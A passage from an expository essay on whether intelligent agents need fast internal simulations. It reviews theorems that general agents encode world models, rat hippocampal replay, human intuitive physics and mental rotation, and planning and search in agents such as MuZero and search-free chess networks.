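An agent that chooses at random gives less away. Faced with an either-or goal, a robot that tosses a fair coin achieves at least half the best possible success rate while knowing nothing about the door. The theorem for random policies therefore requires δ to be below 0.5. Its error bound, for n attempts at a transition, is

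√(2P(1 − P)L/n) + 2L/(3n) + 1/n, where L = ln(2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)).

For 50 attempts at a door with P = 0.5, this gives about 0.11 when δ is 0, compared with 0.07 for an agent that never chooses at random. As δ approaches 0.5, L grows without limit and the guarantee disappears.

Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. An investigator can ask a robot to choose between opening the door r times in a row and failing to open it s times in a row. If the door opens 30% of the time, a perfect robot prefers three failures in a row (34%) to one success (30%), but prefers one success to four failures in a row (24%). From these two choices, the investigator can infer that P is between about 0.28 and 0.32. With such goals, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to (log n)/n, which is faster than one over the square root of n. The objection about artificial goals is also weaker here, because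 choosing between two simple alternatives is more ordinary than counting successes out of 50.

Even when states are hidden and all look the same, an agent that does well at these goals must know the transition probabilities. In a pitch-dark building, for example, the robot can move at random until it happens to push the door, and repeat this until it has made 50 attempts. It might not notice that it has achieved its goal. The robot needs knowledge only for its first move, when it has to judge which option is likelier.

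Cifuentes points out that this result depends on defining goals by the true state of the world. If goals referred only to what the robot can observe, the robot could be optimal in the dark without knowing any probabilities. The result also depends on unlimited time. With a penalty for being slow, moving at random would no longer be the best strategy, and Cifuentes says the result might then be false.

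### When the environment changes

A general agent also has to cope with changes in its environment. Richens and Everitt proved earlier that this requires a *causal* model, which specifies which variables affect which others and how strongly.

In their set-up, an agent observes part of its environment and makes one decision, and its reward depends on both. Someone then alters the environment, for example by fixing one of the variables, and tells the agent what has changed. The agent must decide well without retraining. Its *regret* is how much less reward it gets, on average, than it would with the best possible decision. If its regret is small after every such change, its policy contains enough information to recover an approximate causal model of everything that affects the reward. When the regret is small, the model's errors grow in proportion to it.

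Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who sorts patients by risk and moves to a ward where everyone has already had a certain treatment. Suppose fever was a sign of infection in her earlier patients, but the treatment often causes fever too. She can't experiment on the new patients, so she can keep judging risk well only if she knows how the treatment affects both diseases and symptoms.

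An investigator can recover the causal model by mixing changes in different proportions and finding where the decision switches. Suppose each patient received drug A with probability q and drug B otherwise. Calling a patient high-risk gains 3 points on average after drug A and loses 1 after drug B. The expected gain and loss balance when 3q = 1 − q, so a perfect doctor changes her answer at q = 1/4. The switching point therefore gives the ratio of the gain to the loss, and with enough different mixtures the investigator can calculate all the probabilities in the model.

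The theorem leaves out a few finely balanced environments, such as one where a variable changes how much the reward varies but not its average. More importantly, it covers only decisions that don't affect the environment. This includes sorting patients by risk, but not treating them or most planning. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to those cases. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper whose title claims such an extension.

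Coping with new environments takes more knowledge than coping with new goals. An agent that knows how often smoke and a ringing alarm occur together can plan for either without knowing which causes the other. But if someone presses the alarm's test button, the agent needs to know that alarms don't cause smoke. Richens and colleagues use the same kind of argument to show that transition probabilities don't always determine the direction of cause and effect.

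### Containing a model and running one

Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent cannot be general without learning a model of its world. They argue that this removes a major reason to avoid building a world model explicitly, since a general agent will contain one anyway. They add that training a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its world, and that learning such a model may not be feasible where the world is too unpredictable.

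This conclusion is about what a successful agent contains, not how it learns. The theorem allows model-free learning to produce a general agent, but implies that an investigator could then recover a model from the agent's policy. Brooks could still be right about the best way to build robots, and the theorem doesn't apply to a robot as narrow as Herbert. But if he meant that a general agent doesn't need information about the consequences of its actions, the theorem is strong evidence against him.

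Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's policy encodes a world model. They acknowledge that the main limit of this result is that it doesn't show the agent uses the model, for planning or anything else. Their method also recovers the environment's true probabilities, rather than any beliefs the agent might have about them. An agent that knows its world well but plans badly could fail the theorem's test of competence, so the method might miss what it knows.

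The theorem requires little of an agent's workings. It would apply even to a lookup table that listed the right action for every goal and every history. Nobody could build such a table, since the world with 20 states and 5 actions has about 2 × 10²¹ possible histories containing ten actions. If one existed, though, an investigator could recover all 2,000 probabilities from its first moves. The table would contain information about the world, as a tide table contains information about the tides, but it would never simulate anything.

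A defender of simulation can reply that real agents have too little memory to store such a table. They have to compress it, and the most compact way may be to store the transition probabilities and calculate each action when it is needed. This argument is reasonable, but it requires a limit on the agent's size, which the theorem doesn't include. Researchers have also examined some networks trained without a model and found signs of planning inside them, but that evidence doesn't come from the theorem.

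The theorem also doesn't account for how long the agent takes to think. It measures time in steps, and the environment doesn't change until the agent acts, as in Legg and Hutter's measure. A robot could satisfy every condition and contain an excellent model of falling glasses, yet be too slow to catch one. The theorem therefore supports the claim that general intelligence requires predictive information, but not that it requires simulation, let alone simulation faster than real time. A theorem showing that speed is necessary would need goals with deadlines and a world that keeps changing while the agent thinks. Cifuentes's warning about time penalties suggests that the existing proofs wouldn't automatically extend to that setting.

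If two robots had the same policy, but one used the table and the other ran a model, they would give the same answers to all 12,000 questions. An investigator could tell them apart by timing them, or by oiling the door so that it opens on 90% of pushes instead of 30%. The robot with the model would need to change a few probabilities and could then work out new plans for every goal that involves the door, while the robot with the table would have to replace a vast number of entries. Running a model can therefore help an agent learn more efficiently, even when the model runs no faster than the world.

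## Do people and other animals think by running fast simulations?

An investigator who could see inside the two robots could tell them apart without timing them or oiling the door. Neuroscientists can look inside a rat's brain in a similar way. The *hippocampus*, a brain area that supports memory and navigation, contains *place cells*, each of which fires mainly when the rat is in one spot. As a rat walks from a door to a window, the cells for the door fire first, then those for the middle of the room, then those for the window. When the rat later stops to rest, the same cells sometimes fire in the same order, all within about a tenth of a second. Neuroscientists call this *replay*. If replay helps the rat decide where to go next, it is a simulation that runs much faster than the rat can walk.

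### Routes to the chocolate

In *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, Pfeiffer and Foster (2013) recorded replay in four rats. They implanted 40 tetrodes (bundles of four fine wires) in each rat's hippocampus and recorded between 103 and 250 active cells at once. The rats looked for liquid chocolate in an arena two metres square with 36 wells. In the first half of each trial, the chocolate was in a well that the rat couldn't predict. In the second half, it was in the "home" well, which stayed the same all day and moved the next day. On the first 19 trials of each day, the unpredictable well was different every time, so the rat never made the same trip home twice in those trials.

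While the rats explored, the researchers mapped where each cell fired. Then they looked for moments when a rat was standing still and many cells fired in a burst. For each slice of about 20 milliseconds, they separately calculated which location best explained the cells that were firing, without assuming that the rat's imagined position moved smoothly. Between 25% and 44% of the bursts in each session traced a path that was long and smooth enough to count, for a total of 2,028 paths. None had more than a 2% probability of arising by chance.

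The replayed paths were between 40 and 199 centimetres long and took 104 milliseconds on average. Replaying a one-metre path in a tenth of a second is a speed of 10 metres per second. If a rat runs at half a metre per second (an assumed figure), replay has a real-time factor of about 20, and replaying five routes that each take two seconds to run would take about half a second.

When a rat was away from home, the replayed paths ended at the home well more often than at any other well. They matched the route the rat was about to take better than the one it had just taken, even on the first 19 trials. They also matched its future route better than its heading, so the match wasn't because the rat was already facing its goal. When the rat was about to go somewhere other than home, the paths matched that route and home appeared in them less.

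These results fit the idea that replay is planning, but they come from four rats in an open arena, where the way home is roughly a straight line. Pfeiffer and Foster wrote that it was still unknown whether replay could find the best route around barriers. The results also don't show a rat comparing several routes and picking one, so replay could reflect a choice the rat has already made in some other way.

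### Planning or remembering?

The main alternative is that replay stores and strengthens memories. In an influential version of this view, replay is practice for model-free learning. After a rat finds food, replaying the route backwards passes some of the credit to the earlier turns. One theory adds that the brain replays whichever memories will improve future choices the most. *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation* (Zhou, Kahana and Schapiro, 2026) objects that the brain would have to know how useful each replay will be before performing it. The theory also predicts that replay always favours the present goal, which several experiments contradict.

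Zhou and colleagues built a simpler model in which replay is only remembering. As an animal moves, the model links each place to a *context*, a fading record of the places just before it. Links form faster for new or rewarding places. When the animal rests, its surroundings bring one place to mind, that place brings back its context, and the context brings back another place. The chain continues without repeating a place until it ends by chance or reaches something irrelevant. With a single set of parameters, the model starts replay near the animal's location, favours rewarded places, and sometimes produces routes the animal has never taken.

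Such a model could produce many paths from where a rat is to where the chocolate was, without any planning. It has more trouble explaining why replay changes when the rat is about to go elsewhere, though Pfeiffer and Foster themselves suggest that a memory of the current goal could explain part of this. Zhou and colleagues also aimed to reproduce the general patterns in earlier experiments, not their exact numbers. Another model produces long sweeps of replay through an even simpler mechanism, in which neurons become less responsive after firing. *Dynamical modulation of hippocampal replay through firing rate adaptation* (2026) found that awake replay covers more ground than replay in the sleep that follows, and that replay in a simulated network also covers more ground when this loss of responsiveness is stronger.

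*The hippocampus as a generative model* describes an experiment in which replay didn't match what the animal did next. It favoured places where the animal had been rewarded before and places it hadn't visited lately. In another experiment, replay of a path into unexplored space ran towards the goal about as often as away from it, and the reviewers of *Hippocampal place cells construct reward related sequences through unexplored space* thought this weakened the claim that the animals were constructing a route. Place cells also fire in sequences that represent places ahead of a moving rat. *Hippocampal place cell sequences differ during correct and error trials* (2021) found that these sequences reached further ahead as rats learned where the reward was, but the increase was similar on trials where the rat went wrong.

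Interfering with replay gives better evidence about what it is for. Pfeiffer and Foster cite experiments in which interrupting replay with electrical stimulation harmed awake rats' memory for what they had just done, but not their memory for a fixed rule. Replay therefore seems to matter to behaviour, at least when the right choice keeps changing. However, *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* (2023) reports that animals can take new routes to an unchanging goal when the hippocampus isn't working, so hippocampal replay can't be the only way to find a new route.

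Replay may support planning when a rat pauses between wells and memory when it sleeps. Recent work has added to the evidence for memory. *Long‐Term Memory Updating Parallels Altered Awake and Sleep Hippocampal Replays* (2025) found that replay changed as long-term memories were updated. *Replay of procedural memory is independent of the hippocampus* (2026) found replay during sleep in the dorsal striatum, a region involved in learning skills. Some of this replay ran at the speed of the original movements and some ran faster. Certain forward replays predicted later improvement at the task.

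How much the speed of replay matters depends on what replay is for. A rat that uses replay to choose a route has to finish before it sets off. A sleeping rat has hours and no such deadline, so replaying much faster than real time just lets it fit in more practice. That replay would help build a policy in advance, much as practice gives a person the reflex to catch a falling glass.

### Will the tower fall?

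Recording from hundreds of single cells requires surgery, so most evidence about simulation in people comes from their judgements. In *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding* (2013), Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum proposed that people have an *intuitive physics engine*, a rough mental version of the engines in video games. In their model, the engine runs several times from slightly different starting positions, because nobody sees a scene perfectly, and the person's answer is the average of the runs.

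In the first experiment, 13 people rated on a seven-point scale whether each of 60 towers of 10 blocks would fall, rating every tower six times. The model shifted each block at random, typically by a fifth of the length of its shorter side, and added a force about as strong as a light tap. It then simulated ordinary physics and counted how many blocks fell. Its average ratings correlated 0.92 with people's, where 1 would be a perfect match. The same physics with exact positions and no tap correlated only 0.64, so the noise is an important part of the theory. For example, one finely balanced tower would stand, but people and the noisy model both predicted that it would fall.

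The researchers chose the amount of noise to match these ratings, so a good fit to them alone wouldn't mean much. But with the same settings, the model also predicted which way towers would fall to within 45 degrees of people's average answer for 89% of them. In a harder test, people imagined someone bumping a table with red and yellow blocks on it, and judged which colour was more likely to land on the floor. The correlation between the model's predictions and people's judgments was 0.89 when people didn't know the direction of the bump and 0.86 when they did, though here the model needed stronger bumps than the light tap. Rules based on features such as a tower's height predicted people's answers less well in every experiment.

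People seem to run very few simulations. Averaging four runs halves the random variation of a single run, and averaging a hundred reduces it to a tenth. Battaglia and colleagues found that people's ratings of the same tower varied about as much as their model's ratings did when it averaged three to seven runs. That many runs is enough for a fair guess about whether a tower will fall, because most towers either fall in nearly every run or stand in nearly every run.

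### Errors that a physics engine wouldn't make

Ethan Ludwin-Peery, Neil Bramley, Ernest Davis and Todd Gureckis found in 2020 that people make an error that this theory seems to rule out. They showed people videos of moving objects, stopped them early, and asked how likely various outcomes were. People consistently rated two events happening together as more likely than one of them happening. Suppose someone imagines a ball's flight ten times. It hits the wall in six runs, and in four of those it then drops into a bucket. The runs where both happen can't outnumber the runs where the ball hits the wall. If she ran a new set of simulations for each question, chance would sometimes reverse the order, but not consistently.

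Davis and Marcus object more generally that people draw firm conclusions from far too little information to start a simulation. Someone who shakes a closed biscuit tin of marbles knows that the marbles will stay inside, even if she doesn't know how many there are or where each one is. A physics engine would need a position for every marble. It could simulate thousands of possible arrangements, with no marble escaping in any of them, but she gets the same answer at once from the rule that solid things don't pass through closed lids.

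Psychologists have also known for decades that many people misjudge simple motions. For example, they expect a ball that leaves a curved tube to keep curving. Battaglia and colleagues reply that these mistakes come mostly from explicit reasoning about diagrams, that people do much better when they see or act on real objects, and that most people answered correctly even in the early studies. This is a fair reply to the curved-tube finding, but it applies less well to the 2020 experiments, which used moving scenes.

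In 2021, Ilona Bass, Kevin Smith, Elizabeth Bonawitz and Tomer Ullman offered a better explanation of these errors, proposing that people simulate only the parts of a scene that seem relevant. Suppose a ball will reach a bucket only by bouncing off a wall. Someone asked whether the ball will land in the bucket may leave the wall out of her simulation, so that the simulated ball misses. If the question mentions the wall, she includes it, and so she mistakenly judges "the ball will hit the wall and land in the bucket" more likely than "the ball will land in the bucket." Their model fitted people's errors well. Partial simulation is also faster, because simulating three objects takes less work than simulating thirty.

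People may also skip the simulation altogether. Earlier researchers had explained judgements about balance beams by rules and judgements about towers of blocks by simulation. In *Integrating Heuristic and Simulation-Based Reasoning in Intuitive Physics*, Smith, Battaglia and Tenenbaum (2023) asked people about the stability of arrangements that combined the two, and found signs that people use both methods, with rules saving them the effort of simulating. Two of the three had proposed the physics engine, so the two sides are now closer than they were in 2013. They still disagree about how much people simulate after leaving out part of the scene and using rules for some of the rest, and the real-time factor matters less the more people rely on rules.

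### Does imagination run ahead of events?

We can't tell how fast people run simulations from how well a simulation model fits their judgements about block towers, because people might run several at once or stop each one as soon as the first block slips.

A more direct test is to time a single imagined movement. Shepard and Metzler (1971), in *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects*, showed eight people 1,600 pairs of drawings of objects, each made of ten cubes joined into a bent arm. In half the pairs the objects had the same shape, and in the other half one was a mirror image of the other. People pulled a lever to answer "same" or "different" as fast as they could without making mistakes, and got about 97% right. For matching objects, they took about a second when both faced the same way and four to six seconds when one was turned through 180 degrees. The time rose in a straight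 line with the angle, by about one second for every 60 degrees.

All eight said that they imagined turning one object until it lined up with the other, and that they couldn't do it faster than a certain speed. At 60 degrees per second, half a turn takes three seconds. Someone holding a wooden copy could probably turn it that far in one second, so the imagined rotation would have a real-time factor of about a third. But objects have no natural turning speed, so the factor depends on which physical rotation is used for comparison.

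Walking has a more definite speed. In 1989 Jean Decety, Marc Jeannerod and Claude Prablanc had people look at a target up to 15 metres away and then either walk to it blindfolded or imagine doing so. The two took about the same time, a factor of 1. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn had argued that in experiments like this, people reproduce the time they believe the real event would take, because they think the task requires it. If so, the result doesn't show how fast they could imagine the walk. The objection is weaker for mental rotation, where people were trying to answer quickly and still took several seconds after hundreds of trials.

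People's brains may also go through faster sequences that people don't notice. In 2019 Yunzhe Liu, Raymond Dolan and colleagues measured the magnetic fields of people's brains while the people rested after learning the order of some pictures. The brain patterns for the pictures reappeared in order, a few tens of milliseconds apart. As with rats, this could be planning, memory or both. Stepping through a list of familiar items is also much easier than working out how a new tower will collapse.

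The timing evidence therefore gives little support to the idea that people predict events in time by imagining physical motion at high speed. People who imagine motion at its actual speed, a real-time factor of 1, can still predict an event before it happens if they start early. For example, someone can see a glass near the edge of a shelf and picture it falling before anything touches it. People can also skip most of the intermediate states, as when a person decides she will miss her train without picturing each step to the station.

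### Choosing a tool

Simulating a fall is only part of deciding what to do about it. In *Rapid trial-and-error learning with simulation supports flexible tool use and physical reasoning*, Allen, Smith and Tenenbaum (2019) tested how simulation works together with prior knowledge and learning. They designed a computer game called Virtual Tools, in which a player has to get a red object into a green area. The player picks one of three oddly shaped tools and places it anywhere the rules allow, and then gravity acts on the scene. If the attempt fails, the player resets the scene and tries again. A solution might be to drop a block on one end of a catapult, or to prop up a sagging platform so that a ball can roll across.

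Ninety-four people each played 14 of the 20 levels. They solved 81% of them on average and needed 4.5 attempts per level. Each level was a new problem, so they couldn't have practised the answer, and there were far too many possible placements to find one that works by luck in five tries.

The researchers' model of these players has three parts:

- *Prior knowledge* suggests placing a tool above or below something that can move, since a tool in an empty corner will do nothing.
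- *Simulation* runs each suggestion four times in a noisy physics engine and scores how much closer the red object gets to the green area than it would with no tool. The model acts on the first suggestion that scores well enough. If none of about five does, it tries the best of them.
- *Updating* makes placements near the promising ones more likely in future suggestions, using results from both the simulations and the real attempts.

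The full model needed 4.2 attempts per level on average, and its success rates across the levels correlated 0.86 with people's. The researchers then removed one part at a time. Without prior knowledge, the model searched in useless places. Without simulation, it made attempts that had no chance of working. Without updating, it didn't move towards better ideas. After each removal, the model matched people's progress through the levels significantly less well, and it usually needed more attempts.

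In a second experiment, with 50 new players and 10 new levels, the full model again did well without adjustments, with a correlation of 0.95 for success rates. Removing prior knowledge or simulation again made the model clearly worse, but removing updating made no reliable difference (p = 0.055). The evidence is therefore stronger for prior knowledge and simulation than for updating.

A version that also learned the weight, friction and bounciness of the objects did no better than the version without updating. Players seem to have started with a good enough world model and learned where to look for solutions. Allen and colleagues also trained a model-free program on 4,500 random levels and let it keep updating during play. It solved levels at a rate barely above chance. This result shows the limits of one learning method from 2015 more than those of model-free learning in general.

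People could also do things that the model couldn't. In one level, a tool exactly fitted a hole, which many players noticed at a glance. The model succeeded only 10% of the time, because it could discover the fit only if it happened to simulate it. In another level, the best approach was to work backwards and first get a ball over a barrier. The model had no way to set such a sub-goal, and succeeded 8% of the time. In both levels, choosing better actions to simulate would have helped the model more than running more simulations.

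The experiments support the idea that this kind of problem solving requires simulation, but they don't show that the simulation has to be fast. The model runs about 20 simulations per attempt (five suggestions with four runs each). The scene stays frozen until the player places a tool, so a player who imagined that many simulations slowly would only take longer.

### Quick reactions and test scores

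Psychologists have long known that people with quick reactions tend to do better on intelligence tests. Der and Deary (2017), in *The relationship between intelligence and reaction time varies with age*, measured this in 2,196 people from the Glasgow area, aged about 30, 50 or 69. In the simple test, people pressed a button when a zero appeared on a screen. In the four-choice test, they pressed whichever of four buttons matched the digit shown. The 30-year-olds took an average of 290 milliseconds in the simple test and 539 in the four-choice test.

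Within age groups, intelligence scores correlated between −0.27 and −0.32 with simple reaction times, and between −0.44 and −0.53 with four-choice reaction times. The correlations are negative because people with shorter reaction times tended to score higher. Pooling the age groups strengthened the four-choice correlation to −0.58, but only because older people were both slower and lower scoring. Der and Deary also cite a review of 50 years of research that found correlations from −0.22 for simple reaction times to −0.40 for eight-choice reaction times.

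*Inspection time* tasks remove the need to respond quickly. Two vertical lines appear briefly, and the viewer takes as long as she likes to say which was longer. Her inspection time is the shortest display time at which she is still right on, say, 90% of trials. According to *How Do People Perform an Inspection Time Task*, Grudnik and Kranzler combined 92 studies and found an average correlation of −0.30 between inspection time and IQ. They estimated that it would be −0.51 without measurement error and with a full range of ability among the people tested. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in IQ that goes along with inspection time, which is 9% for the first and 26% for the second.

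Neither test involves predicting anything, so these results don't show that fast prediction makes people intelligent. The digit and the lines have already appeared when the person responds to them. In Der and Deary's test, each new digit appeared after a random delay of one to three seconds, so nobody could tell exactly when it would come. There is no process for a model to run ahead of, and therefore no real-time factor. A person could react very quickly and still be poor at predicting what will happen next.

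The speed of mental rotation is closer to the speed of a simulation. *Two Speed Factors of Visual Recognition Independently Correlated with Fluid Intelligence* measured it along with inspection time and scores on a difficult reasoning test. People who were faster on either measure tended to score higher on the reasoning test, but the correlation between the two speeds was only 0.21 and not statistically significant (p = 0.16). The two may therefore be separate abilities, though the reported figures imply only about 46 participants, too few to rule out a true correlation as high as 0.47.

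Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that speed causes the differences in people's test scores. *Binet's Error* describes two explanations for why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. One compares people to computers that run the same program on faster or slower processors. The other attributes the differences to cognitive control, which includes keeping to a goal and ignoring distractions. A distracted person will be slow to press a button and will also lose her place in a reasoning problem. The test that Der and Deary used may also add to the correlation because it rewarded speed by allowing ten minutes for 65 questions.

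## How much do prediction, search and learning each contribute to an agent's performance?

Experiments on artificial agents give clearer evidence of what prediction, search and learning each contribute than studies of people do, because a programmer can switch off a program's ability to plan without changing anything else, which a psychologist can't do to a person. Most of these experiments use games, because a score measures success and a program can play millions of times.

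### Sutton's case for search and learning

Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that 70 years of AI research show that the most effective methods are general ones that can use more and more computing power. He names two such methods, search and learning. They keep improving as computing gets cheaper, while the human knowledge that researchers build into a program helps at first and later holds it back. For example, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess. About 20 years later, programs that combined search with learning from games against themselves succeeded at Go.

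Both of these examples also depend on prediction, which isn't on Sutton's list. A chess program can search only because it has the rules, which give the exact position that follows each move, so its search is planning with a perfect world model.

Sutton accepts world models that agents learn. *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* (van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides, 2019) describes his 1990 Dyna design, in which an agent learns a model from experience and then uses it for extra practice. In 2022 Sutton listed a model of how the world changes as one of four parts of an intelligent decision-maker, alongside perception, a policy and a value function. He opposes building in a programmer's own ideas about space or objects, so he would presumably object to a hand-written physics engine inside an agent.

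In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) predict that agents will gain superhuman abilities mainly by learning from their own experience instead of from human data. They suggest that such agents could plan with world models. For instance, a health assistant might predict how joining a gym would affect a user's sleep, and later compare the prediction with how the user slept.

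Sutton's history is good evidence that search and learning benefit from more computing power. It doesn't show how much each one contributes, because the winning programs differed from their rivals in many ways. The history also relies heavily on games, which a program can easily replay a million times, whereas a health assistant can't try out that many gyms before recommending one.

### MuZero's partial model

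DeepMind's MuZero combines all three ingredients. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, designed it to plan without knowing the rules of a game. It has three learned parts:

1. The *representation* function turns what the agent has seen, such as the last 32 screens of Ms. Pac-Man, into a set of numbers called the hidden state, s₀.
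2. The *dynamics* function takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state: (rₖ, sₖ) = g(sₖ₋₁, aₖ).
3. The *prediction* function takes a hidden state and estimates which actions are promising (the policy, p) and how much reward will follow (the value, v): (pₖ, vₖ) = f(sₖ).

To choose a move, MuZero builds a tree of possible futures from s₀. In each round, or simulation, it works down the tree, at each point taking the action with the highest

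Q + 1.25 × P × √N / (1 + n).

Q is the action's average value so far, P is the probability the policy gives it, n is how often the search has tried it, and N is the total number of tries for all actions at that point. (The full formula has another term, which matters only in very large searches.) Suppose the policy gives left and right equal probability. The search has tried left 12 times, with an average value of 0.6, and right 4 times, with an average of 0.5. Left scores about 0.79 and right scores 1.0, so the search tries right next, even though left has the higher average value.

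When MuZero's search reaches an untried action, it calls the dynamics and prediction functions once, then uses the new reward and value to update the average value of each action that led there. After 50 simulations in an Atari game, or 800 in a board game, MuZero picks a move, favouring the ones it tried most often.

In training, MuZero predicts five steps ahead and learns to match the actual rewards, the total reward that followed, and how often the search tried each action. The policy therefore learns to predict the search's results, which improves later searches.

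MuZero isn't trained to predict what the screen will look like. Its hidden state can leave out details such as the colour of the walls, and needn't correspond to the true state of the game. Yet it played Go slightly better than its predecessor AlphaZero, which had a perfect simulator of the rules. MuZero also beat the best earlier model-free agent in 42 of 57 Atari games.

An agent can therefore plan very well while simulating only the parts of the world that affect its rewards and choices. But MuZero learned each game separately, with one fixed way of scoring. If points in Ms. Pac-Man began to depend on the colour of the walls, MuZero could not predict the new score from a hidden state that left out colour. An agent with many goals can leave out much less, which fits the theorem by Richens and colleagues that an agent competent at enough goals must have information about every transition.

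The value of a faster model also differed between games. In Go, MuZero kept improving as its search time rose from the 0.1 seconds used in training to 10 seconds. In Atari games, the gains from more search were small and stopped at about 100 simulations, and MuZero played well even when it followed its policy without searching. A model that ran ten times as fast would be an advantage in a timed game of Go but would add little in most Atari games.

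*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists later versions of MuZero that need less experience, learn from recorded data, or handle chance. The original predicted only one outcome for each action, so it could not represent chance events such as dice rolls.

### Removing the planning

*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) tested what MuZero's search contributes. They used eight tasks, including Ms. Pac-Man, Go on a 9×9 board, three simulated movement tasks, and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. On their scale, an untrained network scores 0% and the full MuZero scores 100%.

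| When the agent uses a deep search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Never (it looks one step ahead while learning) | 46.7% |
| To work out what the policy should learn | 68.5% |
| To choose moves during training | 66.7% |
| For both of these | 90.3% |
| For both, and to choose moves in the final test | 100% |

Most of the benefit of search came from using it during training. After that, an agent could usually act on its learned policy alone. Searching during the final test made a big difference only in Go and in one movement task, Acrobot, in which the agent swings up a jointed pendulum.

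The search didn't have to be deep either. Looking two steps ahead during training gave reasonable results even in Go and Sokoban. Go still requires foresight beyond two moves, but the learned value function provides it by estimating, at the end of each short search, how the rest of the game will go without stepping through the moves.

More search sometimes lowered scores. When Hamrick and colleagues gave trained agents 625 simulations per move, several times the usual number, the median score fell by 4.7 percentage points. Errors in the learned model may have built up over long simulations, but replacing the model with the game itself, which makes no such errors, raised the median by only about 2 points. This change more than doubled the score in Ms. Pac-Man, though it also gave the agent information hidden from players about when the ghosts would become dangerous again.

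A search that treated every action equally did badly in Sokoban, even when it used the real game as its model. With five simulations, it tried each of the five actions once and picked the one with the highest value. It did much worse than following the policy without search, probably because the value function was unreliable for actions the agent rarely took. This is good evidence that accurate simulation isn't enough for competence, because an agent also has to judge the outcomes it simulates.

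Hamrick and colleagues also trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes in a simplified Pac-Man and tested them on new ones. Searching with the learned model improved performance very slightly up to 125 simulations, then made it worse. Searching with the real game instead of the learned model worked better, but the agents still scored well below what agents trained on the new mazes would have scored. Hamrick and colleagues conclude that search can't make up for a policy and value function that don't generalize to new situations, and that if they do generalize, the agent may not need a model.

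Later work was more favourable to planning. In 2021 Ankesh Anand and colleagues, including Hamrick, found that MuZero did much better on new game levels when it trained on many different levels and learned to predict features of what it would see. These changes helped less when the task itself was new. The benefit of the extra predictions suggests that a model limited to reward, value and policy may leave out too much for an agent that has to generalise.

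### Remembering instead of modelling

An agent can also use *experience replay*, in which it stores what happened after each action and learns from the same events repeatedly, much as some theories suggest rats do when they rest. Van Hasselt and colleagues asked when a learned model is better than replay.

If an agent uses a model only to predict the results of actions it has already taken, even a perfect model only repeats what is in the agent's memory. An imperfect model is less accurate than that memory and takes more computation to use. A model should help more when the agent uses it to predict the results of actions it hasn't tried, such as turning left now. Van Hasselt and colleagues found that an agent in a small four-room grid did better the further ahead it searched with its learned model.

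One study compared two agents on 26 Atari games, with about two hours of play in each. SimPLe learned to predict the screen and trained its policy entirely inside that model, using 15.2 million simulated steps. A tuned version of Rainbow, a model-free agent, trained on 3.2 million replayed steps. Rainbow matched SimPLe after 70% of the experience, finished about 25% ahead, and won in 17 of the games. The agents also differed in other ways, so the comparison shows only that replay can match a learned model.

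In 2021 EfficientZero, a version of MuZero, took the lead by passing the median human score on these games after the same two hours. Weirui Ye and colleagues had added a training task in which the model's predicted hidden state had to match the one computed from the next real screen. In 2023 BBF, a model-free agent, also reached roughly human level. It too learns to predict its own later internal states, but it never uses those predictions to search. Both results suggest that learning to predict helps an agent learn quickly, even if it doesn't use the predictions to plan.

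### An exchange rate between training and search

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how far training can replace search. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks to play Hex, in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. On a 9×9 board, a program trained with ten times as much computing could play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the computing per move. A program that needed to search 512 positions would need only about 34 after ten times as much training, and 2 or 3 after a hundred times as much, which leaves almost no search for further training to replace.

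Jones had expected that a given improvement in performance would take much less computation during play than during training. He suggests that the two differ because a search only needs to find one good move, while training has to improve the network's play in every position that could arise.

*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that other researchers found similar gains from extra training in Connect Four and Pentago, though this doesn't show that the same exchange rate applies to those games. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022), which studied the two games, notes that smaller networks need less compute for each move, which can matter when moves are timed.

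### Chess without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tried to train a network to play chess without search. They took positions from 10 million human games and had the chess engine Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds estimating the chance of winning after each legal move. They then trained the network to predict these 15 billion estimates. To play, the network predicts the chance of winning for each legal move and picks the move with the highest, without looking at any later positions.

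The largest network played fast games against people on the website Lichess and reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level on that site. Memorization can't explain this rating, because almost every game soon reaches positions that weren't in the training data. Against programs, its rating was only 2299, compared with 2713 for the version of Stockfish that had supplied the estimates. Its occasional tactical mistakes may have hurt its results more against programs.

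The network can play without searching because it was trained on estimates that Stockfish had produced by searching. Producing them on one processor would have taken about 24 years. In easily won positions, the network sometimes switched between ways of winning instead of completing one, so Ruoss and colleagues also let Stockfish choose among its top moves during games when all of them looked almost certain to win.

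They also tested two other programs with and without search, which comes closer to changing one factor at a time. Both programs were already strong from learning alone, and searching 400 positions raised Leela Chess Zero's rating from 2418 to 2858 and AlphaZero's from 1992 to 2470. By the usual formula, Leela with search should win about 93% of the available points against Leela without it.

Later work has narrowed the gap. Ruoss and colleagues cite a newer Leela network that is about as large as theirs but plays better and needs less computation. In December 2024, John Schultz and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that adding search to a language model trained on board games made it play significantly better.

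### Planning that nobody built in

A program without a search procedure may still learn to search inside its network. In 2024 Erik Jenner and colleagues found that Leela's network represents moves it predicts for later in the game. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) went further, studying planning in an agent that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. A box in a corner can never come out, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible.

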